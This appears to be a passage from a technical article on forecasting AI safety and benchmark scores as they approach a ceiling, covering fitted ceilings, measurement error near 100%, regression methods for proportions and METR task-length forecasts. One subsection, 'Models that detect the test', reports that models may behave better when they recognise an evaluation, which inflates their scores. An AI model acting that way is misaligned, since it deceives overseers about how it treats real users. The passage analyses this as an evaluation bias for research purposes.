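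The plateau is 16 points above the best score in the study, so estimating it requires extrapolating both the scaling law and the straight line. A second form of the law, which fitted the lower-quality data better, predicts a remaining loss of 0.52 and a plateau of about 87%. With synthetic images of a quality that was available, both forms predict a plateau of around 84%. These limits apply to one family of models and one style of training.

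The team therefore checked whether people could do better. Three members looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the record-setting model. If people would get all the others right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The attack had made the original object unrecognisable in some pictures and had turned others into convincing pictures of something else. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, using the three members' answers and GPT-4's. Excluding those pictures raises the human estimate to 96.46%.

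This is good evidence that the test has a ceiling below 100%, but weaker evidence that the ceiling is 90%. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they also misclassified some of the unattacked pictures, so the attacks don't account for all their errors. The attacks also targeted only one model. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on more robust models fool people more often, so the share of invalid pictures could grow as classifiers improve. In that case the ceiling would fall as the scores approached it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites the study and, as its title indicates, still treats adversarial examples as unsolved.

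### Fitting a ceiling to three readings

Few safety series come with 238 training runs. The usual alternative is to let the fitting procedure choose the ceiling, and the smallest possible case shows how badly this can go. Under shortfall decay, each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. With three equally spaced readings, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the gains are *d*₁ = *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *d*₂ = *x*₃ − *x*₂, and the fraction is *d*₂/*d*₁. Adding up all the future gains, each smaller than the last by that fraction, gives the distance still to go:

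*K* = *x*₃ + *d*₂²/(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

Suppose a model's successive versions score 78%, 84% and 88%. The gains are 6 and 4 points, so the ceiling is 88 + 16/2, or 96%. The result depends heavily on the last reading:

| Last reading | Gains | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 6, 2 | 87% |
| 87% | 6, 3 | 90% |
| 88% | 6, 4 | 96% |
| 89% | 6, 5 | 114% |
| 90% | 6, 6 | none |

If the last reading were one point lower, the estimated ceiling would fall by six points. If it were one point higher, the ceiling would rise to 114%, which is impossible. With a last reading of 90%, the two gains would be equal, so the curve would be a straight line and the formula would divide by zero. The estimate is even more sensitive to the middle reading. Changing it from 84% to 83.5% would put the ceiling at 108%, and changing it to 84.5% would put it at 92%. In a test with 400 trials, a score near 88% has a standard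 error of about 1.6 points, so differences of this size between readings can easily arise by chance.

The ceiling estimate is sensitive to error because the denominator is the difference between two successive gains, a small number that includes the errors of all three readings. Switching to a free-ceiling logistic doesn't help much. On that curve, the reciprocal of the score approaches 1/*K* by shortfall decay, so the same formula works on 1/*x*₁, 1/*x*₂ and 1/*x*₃. Last readings of 87%, 88% and 89% then give ceilings of 90%, 94.5% and 106%.

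### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

More readings reduce the scatter, but the fitted ceiling can still be consistently too high or consistently too low. Marketing researchers learned this from the Bass model, an S-shaped curve for the spread of new products. Its three parameters represent people who buy on their own initiative, people who imitate earlier buyers, and the eventual size of the market, which is the ceiling. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997) examined a pattern in published studies, where the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of buyers in the last period observed.

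They refitted the model to data on twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. For each 10% rise in the number of buyers so far, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5%. A forecaster who refitted the model every year would have kept raising their estimate of the market's size.

Van Den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data in which the Bass model of how products spread was exactly right, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. The drift therefore need not come from a wrong model. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30%. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, there were fewer points, and the last observation was further below the true ceiling. Short safety series often have all three problems. If the same 20% bias applied to a score with a true ceiling of 95%, the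 fitted ceiling would be 76%.

The researchers traced the bias to ill-conditioning, which means that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. Early on, a fast rise to a low ceiling looks almost the same as a slower rise to a high one. Adding free parameters increased the drift in six of the innovations. A follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates move in opposite directions depending on the skew of the curve, so a forecaster cannot simply add a fixed correction.

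Something similar seems to have happened with AI scores. A commenter on an AI forum fitted logistic and probit-shaped curves with free ceilings to four rankings, hoping to measure the share of tasks that no model could solve. Every curve levelled off below 80%. The commenter found an error rate of more than 20% implausible and suspected that a slowdown in progress had lowered the fitted ceilings.

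The analysis used scores from SWE-bench Verified, which have since passed 80%. OpenAI reported that the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a public leaderboard, later listed the top model at about 90%. Some of that improvement came from models having seen the answers in training. But a curve fitted to reported scores forecasts reported scores, whatever the reason for the gains, so the commenter was right not to believe that the ceiling on this test was below 80%.

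### Choosing a ceiling without fitting it

A short series can't locate its own ceiling, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere, most directly from an audit of the test. For a safety score, this means reading the cases that nearly every model fails and checking whether a well-behaved model could have passed. Audits are slow, and auditors disagree, as with the ceilings of 90–95% and 84% for the same coding test. An audit also gives the ceiling for an honest attempt, which models may exceed if they have seen the answers or if the grader is lenient. It is still better evidence than a fitted ceiling, because it doesn't depend on noise in the last few scores.

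A second option is a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each ceiling is before anyone looks at the series. The fit then combines it with the data. A prior can rule out ceilings above 100% and give little weight to ones that would imply a third of the test is invalid. But with few readings, the estimated ceiling depends almost entirely on the prior. If each reading in the example has a standard error of 1.6 points, the scores of 78%, 84% and 88% are only about 1.1 times as likely under a ceiling of 96% as under one of 90%. Someone who began by thinking 90% twice as likely as 96% would still think it nearly twice as likely afterwards. The prior should therefore be wide, and the forecaster should publish it with the forecast.

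The third option is to repeat the forecast with several fixed ceilings. This table shows the results for the same three readings, with a shortfall-decay curve fitted for each ceiling. Time is measured from the last reading, in intervals between readings.

| Assumed ceiling | Largest miss, in points | Time to 90% | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | never | never |
| 92% | 0.3 | 1.3 | never |
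| 96% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 98% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

All five curves pass within about half a point of every reading, so the data give almost no reason to prefer one. The choice of curve hardly changes the forecast for a 90% target as long as the ceiling is 96% or more, but the forecast for a 95% target ranges from about three intervals to never.

For most short series, it is best to use an audit to set a plausible range for the ceiling, then report the forecast at several values within that range. A prior over the ceiling is worth adding when someone needs a single probability, such as the chance of reaching the target by a given year. The prior should also be based on an audit or similar evidence, because otherwise it is only a guess.

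If the target lies above every plausible ceiling, the test needs repair before anyone forecasts a date. Bartoldson and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 by removing the 727 invalid pictures. That alone raised their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, so older classifiers would need rescoring on the same reduced set.

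## How does measurement error behave near the ceiling?

A model with a true score of 98% fails four items of a 200-item test on average. By chance it may fail two or six, giving a measured score of 99% or 97%. Those scores are only two percentage points apart, but their logits are 4.6 and 3.5. In the earlier logit-linear example, where the logit rose by 0.55 a year, that gap would represent two years of progress. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on how much weight the fitting method gives to the scores closest to the ceiling.

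### Standard errors on the two scales

Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a single trial lands 1 − *p* above the mean with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Over *n* independent trials, the variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). The score is the number of successes divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

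variance of the score = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error.

The delta method converts the result to the logit scale. A small error in the score changes the logit by that error times the slope of the logit, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The variance changes by the square of the slope:

variance of the logit ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × 1/(*p*(1 − *p*))² = 1/(*np*(1 − *p*))

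For a test with 200 items, the standard errors are:

| True score | Standard error, in points | Standard error, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Both columns show heteroskedastic error, meaning error whose size differs from score to score. As a score approaches 100%, its error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits.

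Near the ceiling, *np*(1 − *p*) is almost the same as the expected number of failures, so the standard error of the logit is about one divided by the square root of that number. With four expected failures, the standard error is about 0.5 logits whether the test has 200 items or 20,000. This delta-method estimate is rough with so few failures because the true error is asymmetric. Starting from four failures in 200 items, two fewer failures raise the logit by 0.70, while two more lower it by 0.42.

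### Which readings a fit trusts

Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared misses. When the size of the error varies between readings, the forecaster should divide each squared miss by the variance of that reading, so that noisier readings count less. This gives a weight of *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a fit on raw scores and *np*(1 − *p*) for a fit on logits.

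These weights look contradictory, since the first is largest near the ceiling and the second is smallest there. However, a miss of *d* in the score is a miss of about *d*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) in the logit, so

*np*(1 − *p*) × (*d*/(*p*(1 − *p*)))² = *nd*²/(*p*(1 − *p*))

and the two weighted fits nearly agree. Unweighted fits do not. With 200 items, the variance at 98% is a thirteenth of the variance at 50% on the raw scale, but thirteen times as large on the logit scale. An unweighted fit on raw scores trusts the 98% reading too little, and an unweighted fit on logits trusts it too much.

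Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 60%, 75%, 85% and 98% on the same 200-item test. All three fits below use a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The second fit uses binomial regression, which applies the correct weights automatically.

| Fit | Growth, in logits per year | Years from last reading to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, raw scores | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Binomial regression | 0.88 | 1.9 |
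| Unweighted, logits | 1.11 | 1.0 |

The unweighted logit fit rises fastest because it makes no allowance for measurement error in the jump from 85% to 98%, even though the last logit depends on only four failures. Two more failures in the last test would delay this fit's crossing date by five months, and the date from binomial regression by between two and three months.

The weights depend on the true score, which nobody knows. If the measured score is substituted, a model that scores high by luck gets too little weight on the logit scale. In the example, this pushes the forecast out to 2.3 years. Binomial regression takes *p* from the fitted curve instead, then updates the weights and the curve in turn until they stop changing.

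### Perfect scores and small tests

A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so a fit on logits can't use it without an adjustment. The most common adjustment adds half a success and half a failure to each count. A model with no failures in 100 trials then has a logit of ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the logit is ln(1,000.5/0.5), or 7.6. If a developer enlarges its test from 100 to 1,000 trials between two releases and both models score perfectly, the logit rises by 2.3 even if the models behave identically. A trend of 0.55 logits a year would take more than four years to produce the same rise.

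Adding half a count also pulls every score towards 50%. The blog post *flattened logistic regression vs* (2016) defends this for psychology experiments, where people can score 100% over a few trials without being perfect. This is reasonable when describing one person's ability, but in a time series the pull is stronger for smaller tests.

The rule of three gives a better summary of a perfect score. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. A model with no failures in 100 trials could therefore have a true score as low as 97%. Supporting a claim of at least 99% with 95% confidence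 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000.

The rule gives an upper limit, so using 3/*n* as the reading would make the model look worse than it probably is. A Bayesian estimate combines the count with a prior, and the choice of prior matters a good deal. After no failures in 100 trials, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.98%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to add little information, gives 0.50%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting advice and argues for using whatever real information exists. It also warns against using a deliberately cautious upper limit in later calculations, and fitting a trend is one such calculation.

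The usual error bars also fail at 100%. They extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent trials follow a bell curve. The standard error is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, so a perfect score gets a bar of zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 items, with true accuracies drawn evenly from between 0% and 100%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

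That figure averages over the whole scale, and the intervals do worse near the top. A model with a true score of 98% gets a perfect score on about 13% of 100-item tests, which gives an error bar with no width. So the standard interval contains the true score only about 87% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates error by resampling the results, can't fix this, because resampling a hundred successes always gives a hundred successes.

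Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 196 successes in 200, the standard interval runs from 96.1% to 99.9% and the Wilson interval from 95.0% to 99.2%. For 100 successes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%. They accept the standard formula for tests with thousands of items, but near the ceiling even thousands can be too few. A model with a true score of 99.9% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a 3,000-item test.

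Measurement error causes problems at lower scores when the ceiling is below 100%. If the ceiling is 97% and a model's true score is 96%, the standard error on 200 items is 1.4 points, which is more than the 1-point gap to the ceiling. Many measured scores would then be at or above the ceiling, where the logit relative to it is undefined.

### Regression methods for fractions

Binomial regression is the natural choice when the data are counts. It calculates the probability of each count under a candidate curve and chooses the curve that makes the full set of counts most probable. In practice, it maximises the sum, over all the readings, of

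*x* ln *p* + (*n* − *x*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *x* is the number of successes and *p* comes from the curve. With the logit-linear curve, this is ordinary logistic regression.

Binomial regression needs no adjustment for a perfect score, which adds *n* ln *p* to the log-likelihood. A perfect score pulls the curve upwards, but less and less as *p* rises. A hundred successes in a row are 2.5 times as probable under a true score of 99.9% as under 99%, but only 1.1 times as probable under 99.99% as under 99.9%. If the last model in the example had scored 100% instead of 98%, binomial regression would reach 99% a year and a half after that reading, while an unweighted fit on logits with half a count added would reach it about two months before the reading. Even binomial regression fails if every reading after the first is perfect, because the best-fitting growth rate is then infinite.

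Some scores aren't counts. Petri's misconduct scores, for instance, are averages of ratings between 0 and 1, so there is no *x* out of *n*. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, developed a method for such data, now known as fractional logit. It puts the score *y* itself into the same formula:

*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

One study examined the share of workers who join their company's pension plan. Everyone had joined in about 40% of the plans, so adjusting the extreme values would have meant altering a large part of the data. The study used a method that accepts scores of exactly 0 and 1. With enough data, this method finds the right curve whatever the distribution of the errors, as long as the average score follows a curve of the assumed shape.

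If every test has the same number of items, fractional logit gives the same curve as binomial regression. If the sizes differ, it still gives a 50-item test the same weight as a 5,000-item one. Papke and Wooldridge calculate standard errors from how far the scores actually fall from the curve, instead of assuming the binomial formula. This is sensible, but the theory behind it assumes many observations. With four readings and a two-parameter curve, only two independent pieces of information remain about the size of those misses.

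Beta regression goes further and assumes that the scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions confined between 0 and 1 (Ferrari and Cribari-Neto, 2004, *Beta Regression for Modelling Rates and Proportions*). *Beta Regression in R* (Cribari-Neto and Zeileis, 2010) gives the variance as *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + φ), where φ measures precision. This is the binomial formula with 1 + φ in place of *n*, except that the fit estimates φ from the scatter. Smithson and Verkuilen, in *A better lemon squeezer?*, also let the precision vary between readings, which takes at least one more parameter. A long series can have enough data for this, but five points are barely enough to estimate a single φ.

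Beta regression also fails on perfect scores, because the beta density at exactly 0 or 1 is either zero or infinite. Smithson and Verkuilen proposed squeezing all the scores towards the middle first:

adjusted score = (*y*(*N* − 1) + 0.5)/*N*

Here *N* is the number of readings in the dataset, not the number of test items. With hundreds of readings the change is tiny, but in a series of five, a perfect score becomes 90% and a score of 98% becomes 88.4%. Applying this default to a short safety series would erase most of the progress near the ceiling.

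The squeeze can change conclusions in larger datasets too. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, reanalysed reading scores from 44 children, 13 of whom had perfect scores. The evidence that IQ affected reading differently in dyslexic and other children ranged from weak to strong, depending on the size of the squeeze. Their method treats a perfect score as a sign that the child's ability exceeds what the test can measure. That interpretation also suits an AI model that passes every item, but the method requires fitting one more parameter.

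For forecasting from a short series, binomial regression is the best default for counts, and fractional logit for averages of ratings.

### The arcsine transform

An older remedy is to transform the scores so that their errors have about the same variance. The arcsine transform replaces a score *p* with the angle whose sine is √*p*. By the delta method, the variance of this angle is about 1/(4*n*) for a test of *n* items, whatever the score. If all the tests are the same size, an unweighted fit therefore gives every score the right weight.

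*The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011) argues that ecologists should stop using the arcsine transformation. The variance of the transformed score is not constant when *p* is close to 0 or 1, which is where safety scores tend to be. More seriously for forecasting, the transformed score is an angle that can't exceed 90 degrees. A rising straight line eventually passes that limit, and converting it back to a score then gives a curve that falls. Warton and Hui found this reversal at the low end of the scale in a study of leaf damage. Damage increased with the time a leaf took to expand, yet the fit predicted the same loss, 0.42%, for leaves that took 5.35 days and 19 days.

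In the four-model example, an unweighted arcsine fit reaches 100% one year after the last reading and falls back to 88% two years later.

A reply, *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, objects that the logit exaggerates differences in variance and that logistic regression on proportions produces too many false positives. This is a fair objection to an unweighted fit on logits, but binomial regression uses the logit only for the shape of the curve and takes its weights from the binomial formula, so it handles the unequal variances. The arcsine still works for comparing groups in the middle of the scale, but not for extending a trend towards the ceiling.

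### Averaging on one scale and converting to another

If two models score 90% and 99%, their average is 94.5%. Their average logit is 3.40, which converts back to 96.8%, so the shortfall from 100% is 3.2 points instead of 5.5. The two averages differ because the logit curve bends, an example of Jensen's inequality. When different scores are all above 50%, averaging their logits always gives the higher result.

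The same thing happens to forecasts. Suppose a fit predicts a logit of 4.6, or 99%, for next year's model, with a standard deviation of one logit. A result one logit lower is a score of 97.3%, but one logit higher is only 99.6%. The average over all possible scores is therefore about 98.4%, which is 1.6 points short of 100% instead of 1. The median is still 99%, because converting logits to percentages doesn't change the order of the outcomes. So on the date when a logit-linear fit crosses the target, the score has a 50% chance of having reached it, and the average score reaches it later.

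Papke and Wooldridge object to fitting logits for this reason, and they avoid the problem by modelling the average score directly. They also mention Duan's smearing method, which corrects an existing logit fit. The forecaster adds each residual from the fit to the predicted logit, converts each result to a score, and averages the scores. In the four-model example, this lowers a prediction of 99% to 98.9%. With only four residuals, the correction probably understates the true spread.

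### Related items and shared tests

The formulas so far assume independent trials, but test items often come in groups. A safety test might contain 20 scenarios with ten variants each, and a model that behaves badly in one variant will probably do so in others. If ρ is the correlation between results in the same group and *m* is the group size, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so 200 items carry as much information as 54 independent ones. At a score of 98%, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

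Standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same item, according to a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) cited in *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models. Petri 2.0 produces 1,086 scores per model from only 181 scenarios, using two auditors and three judges for each. If the six scores for each scenario always agreed, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.4.

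A forecaster can estimate the extra variance from the data by checking whether scores on items in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average. But this adjustment also needs a large sample. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped items, neither the simple nor the adjusted standard intervals reached their stated coverage on small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached its stated coverage at every sample size.

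Successive models usually take the same test, and a hard item tends to lower all their scores, so its effect partly cancels when the forecaster compares one model with another. The estimated growth rate is therefore more precise than the formula for independent errors implies. The estimated level is not, because an unusually easy set of items raises the whole series and makes the forecast crossing date earlier. If the target is a score on that exact set of items, their difficulty is part of the target's definition and does not count as error.

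### Differences between models

Two models with the same release date and similar training can still differ in score by more than sampling error explains. One may have had a better batch of safety data, or may suit the test's format. Statisticians use the term overdispersion for scatter beyond what the binomial formula predicts. Warton and Hui suggest checking for it with the deviance, a measure of how badly the curve misses the counts. If there is none, the deviance divided by the number of readings minus the number of parameters should be about 1. In their example, on the share of fish with empty stomachs, the ratio was about 21 because species differed in ways that the model left out.

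For the four-model series, the deviance is 8.2 and its ratio to the degrees of freedom is about 4. Adjusting for this would roughly double the standard errors. A ratio that high would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Either these models differ for reasons unrelated to their dates, or progress didn't follow a logit-linear curve, and four points are too few to tell which.

Differences between models also change the correct weights. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of τ logits, the weight on the logit scale becomes

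1/(τ² + 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)))

With τ at 0.3 and 200 items, a reading at 50% should get about three times the weight of one at 98%, instead of thirteen times. With 5,000 items, sampling error is small compared with τ, and the two readings should get nearly equal weight, so an unweighted fit on logits is close to correct. At that point, adding items to the test makes the forecast hardly any more precise, and only adding more models would help.

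Estimating τ takes more readings than most safety series have. Warton and Hui tested the usual approach, which adds a random shift for each observation, on simulated overdispersed data. With three observations in each group, its false positive rate reached 11% instead of the intended 5%.

### Record series

A record series keeps only the best score so far, so it keeps lucky errors and discards unlucky ones. Suppose that ten models all have a true score of 95% and each takes a 200-item test once. The record would rise anyway:

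| Models tested | Average record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 95.9% |
| 5 | 96.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% |

After five models, failures appear to have fallen by a third, although the models have not improved. The record score also rises quickly at first and then more slowly, much like a score approaching a ceiling. A forecaster could fit a smooth curve to this series and get a date for reaching the target from noise alone.

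The bias from lucky scores is small when real progress between models is much larger than the standard error, as it often is early in a series. Near the ceiling, gains shrink to a point or less, and luck can account for much of them. Readings in a series of record scores also depend on one another, because a lucky score remains the record until another model beats it. Counting that score again as a new data point makes the series look more precise than it is.

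The simplest solution is to fit the curve to all the models' scores, including those that fell short of the record. If only the leading models matter, the developer can retest each new record holder on fresh trials and use the second score. The first score is biased upwards because lucky scores are more likely to set records, but the second avoids this bias because it played no part in choosing the model.

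### Models that detect the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured score contains an error that a larger sample cannot reduce. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the test conversations, its measured misconduct rate is 7%. If its successor recognises 50%, the measured rate falls to 5%. The logit of the measured good-behaviour rate rises by 0.36, even though both models treat real users the same way.

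By Anthropic's figures, test awareness rose from 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. If this awareness removed all misconduct, the rise alone would lower the measured rate by about 16%, even if the two models behaved the same when unaware. The real effect may be much smaller, since models that recognise a test don't always behave well, but peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests that it can be large for some models.

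A constant bias would shift the whole series but leave its growth rate on the logit scale roughly unchanged near the ceiling. A bias that grows with each release adds to the growth rate, and a curve fitted to the scores will project that added growth into the future. Weighting the scores differently can't remove this bias, because better behaviour and better detection of tests can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Separating them requires another measurement, such as running the same scenarios with and without cues that they are a test, for every model in the series.

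## Can a handful of points tell the curves apart?

Even if every reading in a safety series were free of bias, a few readings would rarely be enough to choose a curve. In the earlier example, a score rises from 50% to 75% in two years. Two of the curves give these scores at six-month intervals:

| Years | Logit-linear | Shortfall decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
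| 1 | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 1.5 | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The curves are never more than 1.3 points apart, while the standard error of a score in this range is more than 3 points on a 200-item test. Yet the logit-linear curve reaches 99% almost three years before the other.

A forecaster could fit both curves to five such readings and keep the one that fits better. If one of the two is correct and chance is the only source of error, this picks the wrong curve about 43% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about 18,000 items per test.

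### Why an early logistic looks exponential

Low scores cause a similar confusion between a logistic curve and an exponential one. A logistic curve with ceiling *K* and midpoint *m* has the formula

*p* = *K*/(1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Long before the midpoint, exp(−*r*(*t* − *m*)) is so large that the 1 hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves an exponential curve:

*E* = *K* exp(*r*(*t* − *m*))

Dividing the logistic by this exponential and rearranging gives

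*p* = *E*(1 − *p*/*K*)

When the score has reached a fraction *x* of its ceiling, it lies below the matching exponential by the same fraction *x* of the exponential's value. With a ceiling of 100% and a score of 10%, the exponential is at 11.1%, a gap of about 1 point. On a 100-item test, the standard error at that score is 3 points. The test would need about 2,900 items for the gap to be twice the standard error.

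In practice the gap is even smaller, because the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same readings. Suppose the odds of success double every year, so that five yearly scores are 0.7%, 1.4%, 2.7%, 5.3% and 10.0%. These scores lie on a logistic curve, but an exponential fitted to their logarithms passes within 0.2 percentage points of each one. The exponential reaches 100% about 3.4 years after the last reading, when the logistic curve is at 54%.

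Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if changing it would change the data in a way that no change in the other parameters could reproduce. In the early formula, *K* and *m* appear only in the product *K* exp(−*rm*), so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*r* years leaves the exponential unchanged. The full logistic formula does distinguish the two cases, so error-free data would reveal the ceiling, but the difference is too small to detect in real data. When the exponential is at 5%, a logistic with a ceiling of 100% is at 4.8%, and one with a ceiling of 50% is at 4.5%.

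Most safety scores are in the upper half of the scale. The same problem arises there with shortfall decay, because the logistic resembles it near the ceiling. At 90%, the gap between the two curves is again about 1 point.

### Why a close fit is not enough

Forecasters often support their choice of curve with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses)/(sum of squared distances from the average score)

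Almost any rising curve gets a high R² on a steadily rising series. For the earlier readings of 78%, 84% and 88%, shortfall decay has an R² above 0.98 whether the ceiling is 90% or 100%, but the curve can reach 95% only with the 100% ceiling.

R² also tends to be higher for more flexible curves. A logistic with a free ceiling includes the logistic with a ceiling fixed at 100% as a special case, so its R² can't be lower when both are fitted to raw scores by least squares. The extra parameter will usually fit some of the noise and raise R² even if the true ceiling is 100%.

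Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimates having made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits to historical series, and describes excellent fits whose forecasts later proved wrong. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, likewise warn that a logistic curve's good fit to infections so far does not imply accurate predictions, whatever the fitting algorithm.

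### A penalty for extra parameters

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, estimates how well a fitted curve would predict fresh data from the same process. It combines the size of the misses with a penalty of 2 for every parameter. AICc adds a correction for small samples. For a least-squares fit to *n* readings with *k* parameters,

AICc = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k* + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

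where RSS is the sum of squared misses. A lower value is better. The count *k* includes the variance of the errors, which the fit also has to estimate. A logit-linear fit therefore has three parameters and a free-ceiling logistic has four.

The last two terms of the formula are the penalty. The right-hand column below shows how many times smaller the free-ceiling logistic's RSS must be for it to be selected when both curves are fitted on the same scale.

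| Readings | Penalty, logit-linear | Penalty, free ceiling | Required reduction in RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | undefined | – |
| 6 | 18 | 48 | 148 times |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 7.4 times |
| 8 | 12 | 21.3 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 1.2 times |

With five readings, the denominator in AICc's correction term is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0 for the free-ceiling logistic, so AICc is undefined. With four, the denominator is −1 and the total penalty is −32. Software that doesn't check for this would reward the curve for having too many parameters.

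With six readings, AICc selects a ceiling of 100% unless estimating the ceiling from the data makes the typical error about twelve times smaller. That choice is almost automatic, so it is hardly evidence that the ceiling is 100%. It mainly reflects that six readings are too few to estimate a ceiling. By ten readings, the choice starts to depend on the data.

AICc doesn't help to choose between curves that have the same number of parameters. Exponential growth, shortfall decay, the logit-linear curve, and the Gompertz and probit curves with a ceiling of 100% all have two, plus the error variance. Their penalties are equal, so choosing by AICc is the same as choosing the curve with the smallest misses. In the opening example, that method picks the wrong curve 43% of the time.

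AICc values from a fit on logits and a fit on raw scores are not comparable, because the residuals are in different units. Adding 2 ln(*p*(1 − *p*)) to the logit fit's AICc for each measured score *p* corrects for this. Binomial regression has no separate error variance, so each curve has one parameter fewer, and with five readings the AICc penalties are 10 for the logit-linear curve and 30 for the free-ceiling logistic. These penalties are only rough guides, because the small-sample correction assumes normally distributed errors.

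### Four trajectories for METR's data

METR's task-length data are far more detailed than most safety series because they include each model's results on each task. METR first uses the logistic curve described earlier to estimate the task length at which each model has a 50% chance of success. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those lengths over time.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced the two steps with a single Bayesian model. Educational testers have used models of this kind since the 1960s to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. Here, each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. Average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task, but tasks of the same length can vary randomly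 in difficulty.

Moss then tried four curves for how ability changes over time. A straight line means that task length grows exponentially, and a quadratic curve means that it grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend upward or downward, and an S-curve levels off, like the one that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. Moss compared the curves using a score that estimates how well each one predicts a result left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points and the predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate, so Moss treated the comparison as a tie.

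The forecasts were far apart. The table gives the average date when each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of two lengths, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Shape | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
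| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For 125-year tasks, the linear and quadratic averages are 31 months apart. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within one curve shape, so a forecaster who published just the linear result would give a 28-month range and leave out the larger uncertainty about which shape is right. Moss adds that these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exactly known.

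Within the power-law family, the data did not support slower-than-exponential growth, but the saturating curve fitted about as well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The fitted probability distribution for that date was about the same as the one Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data added almost no information about it.

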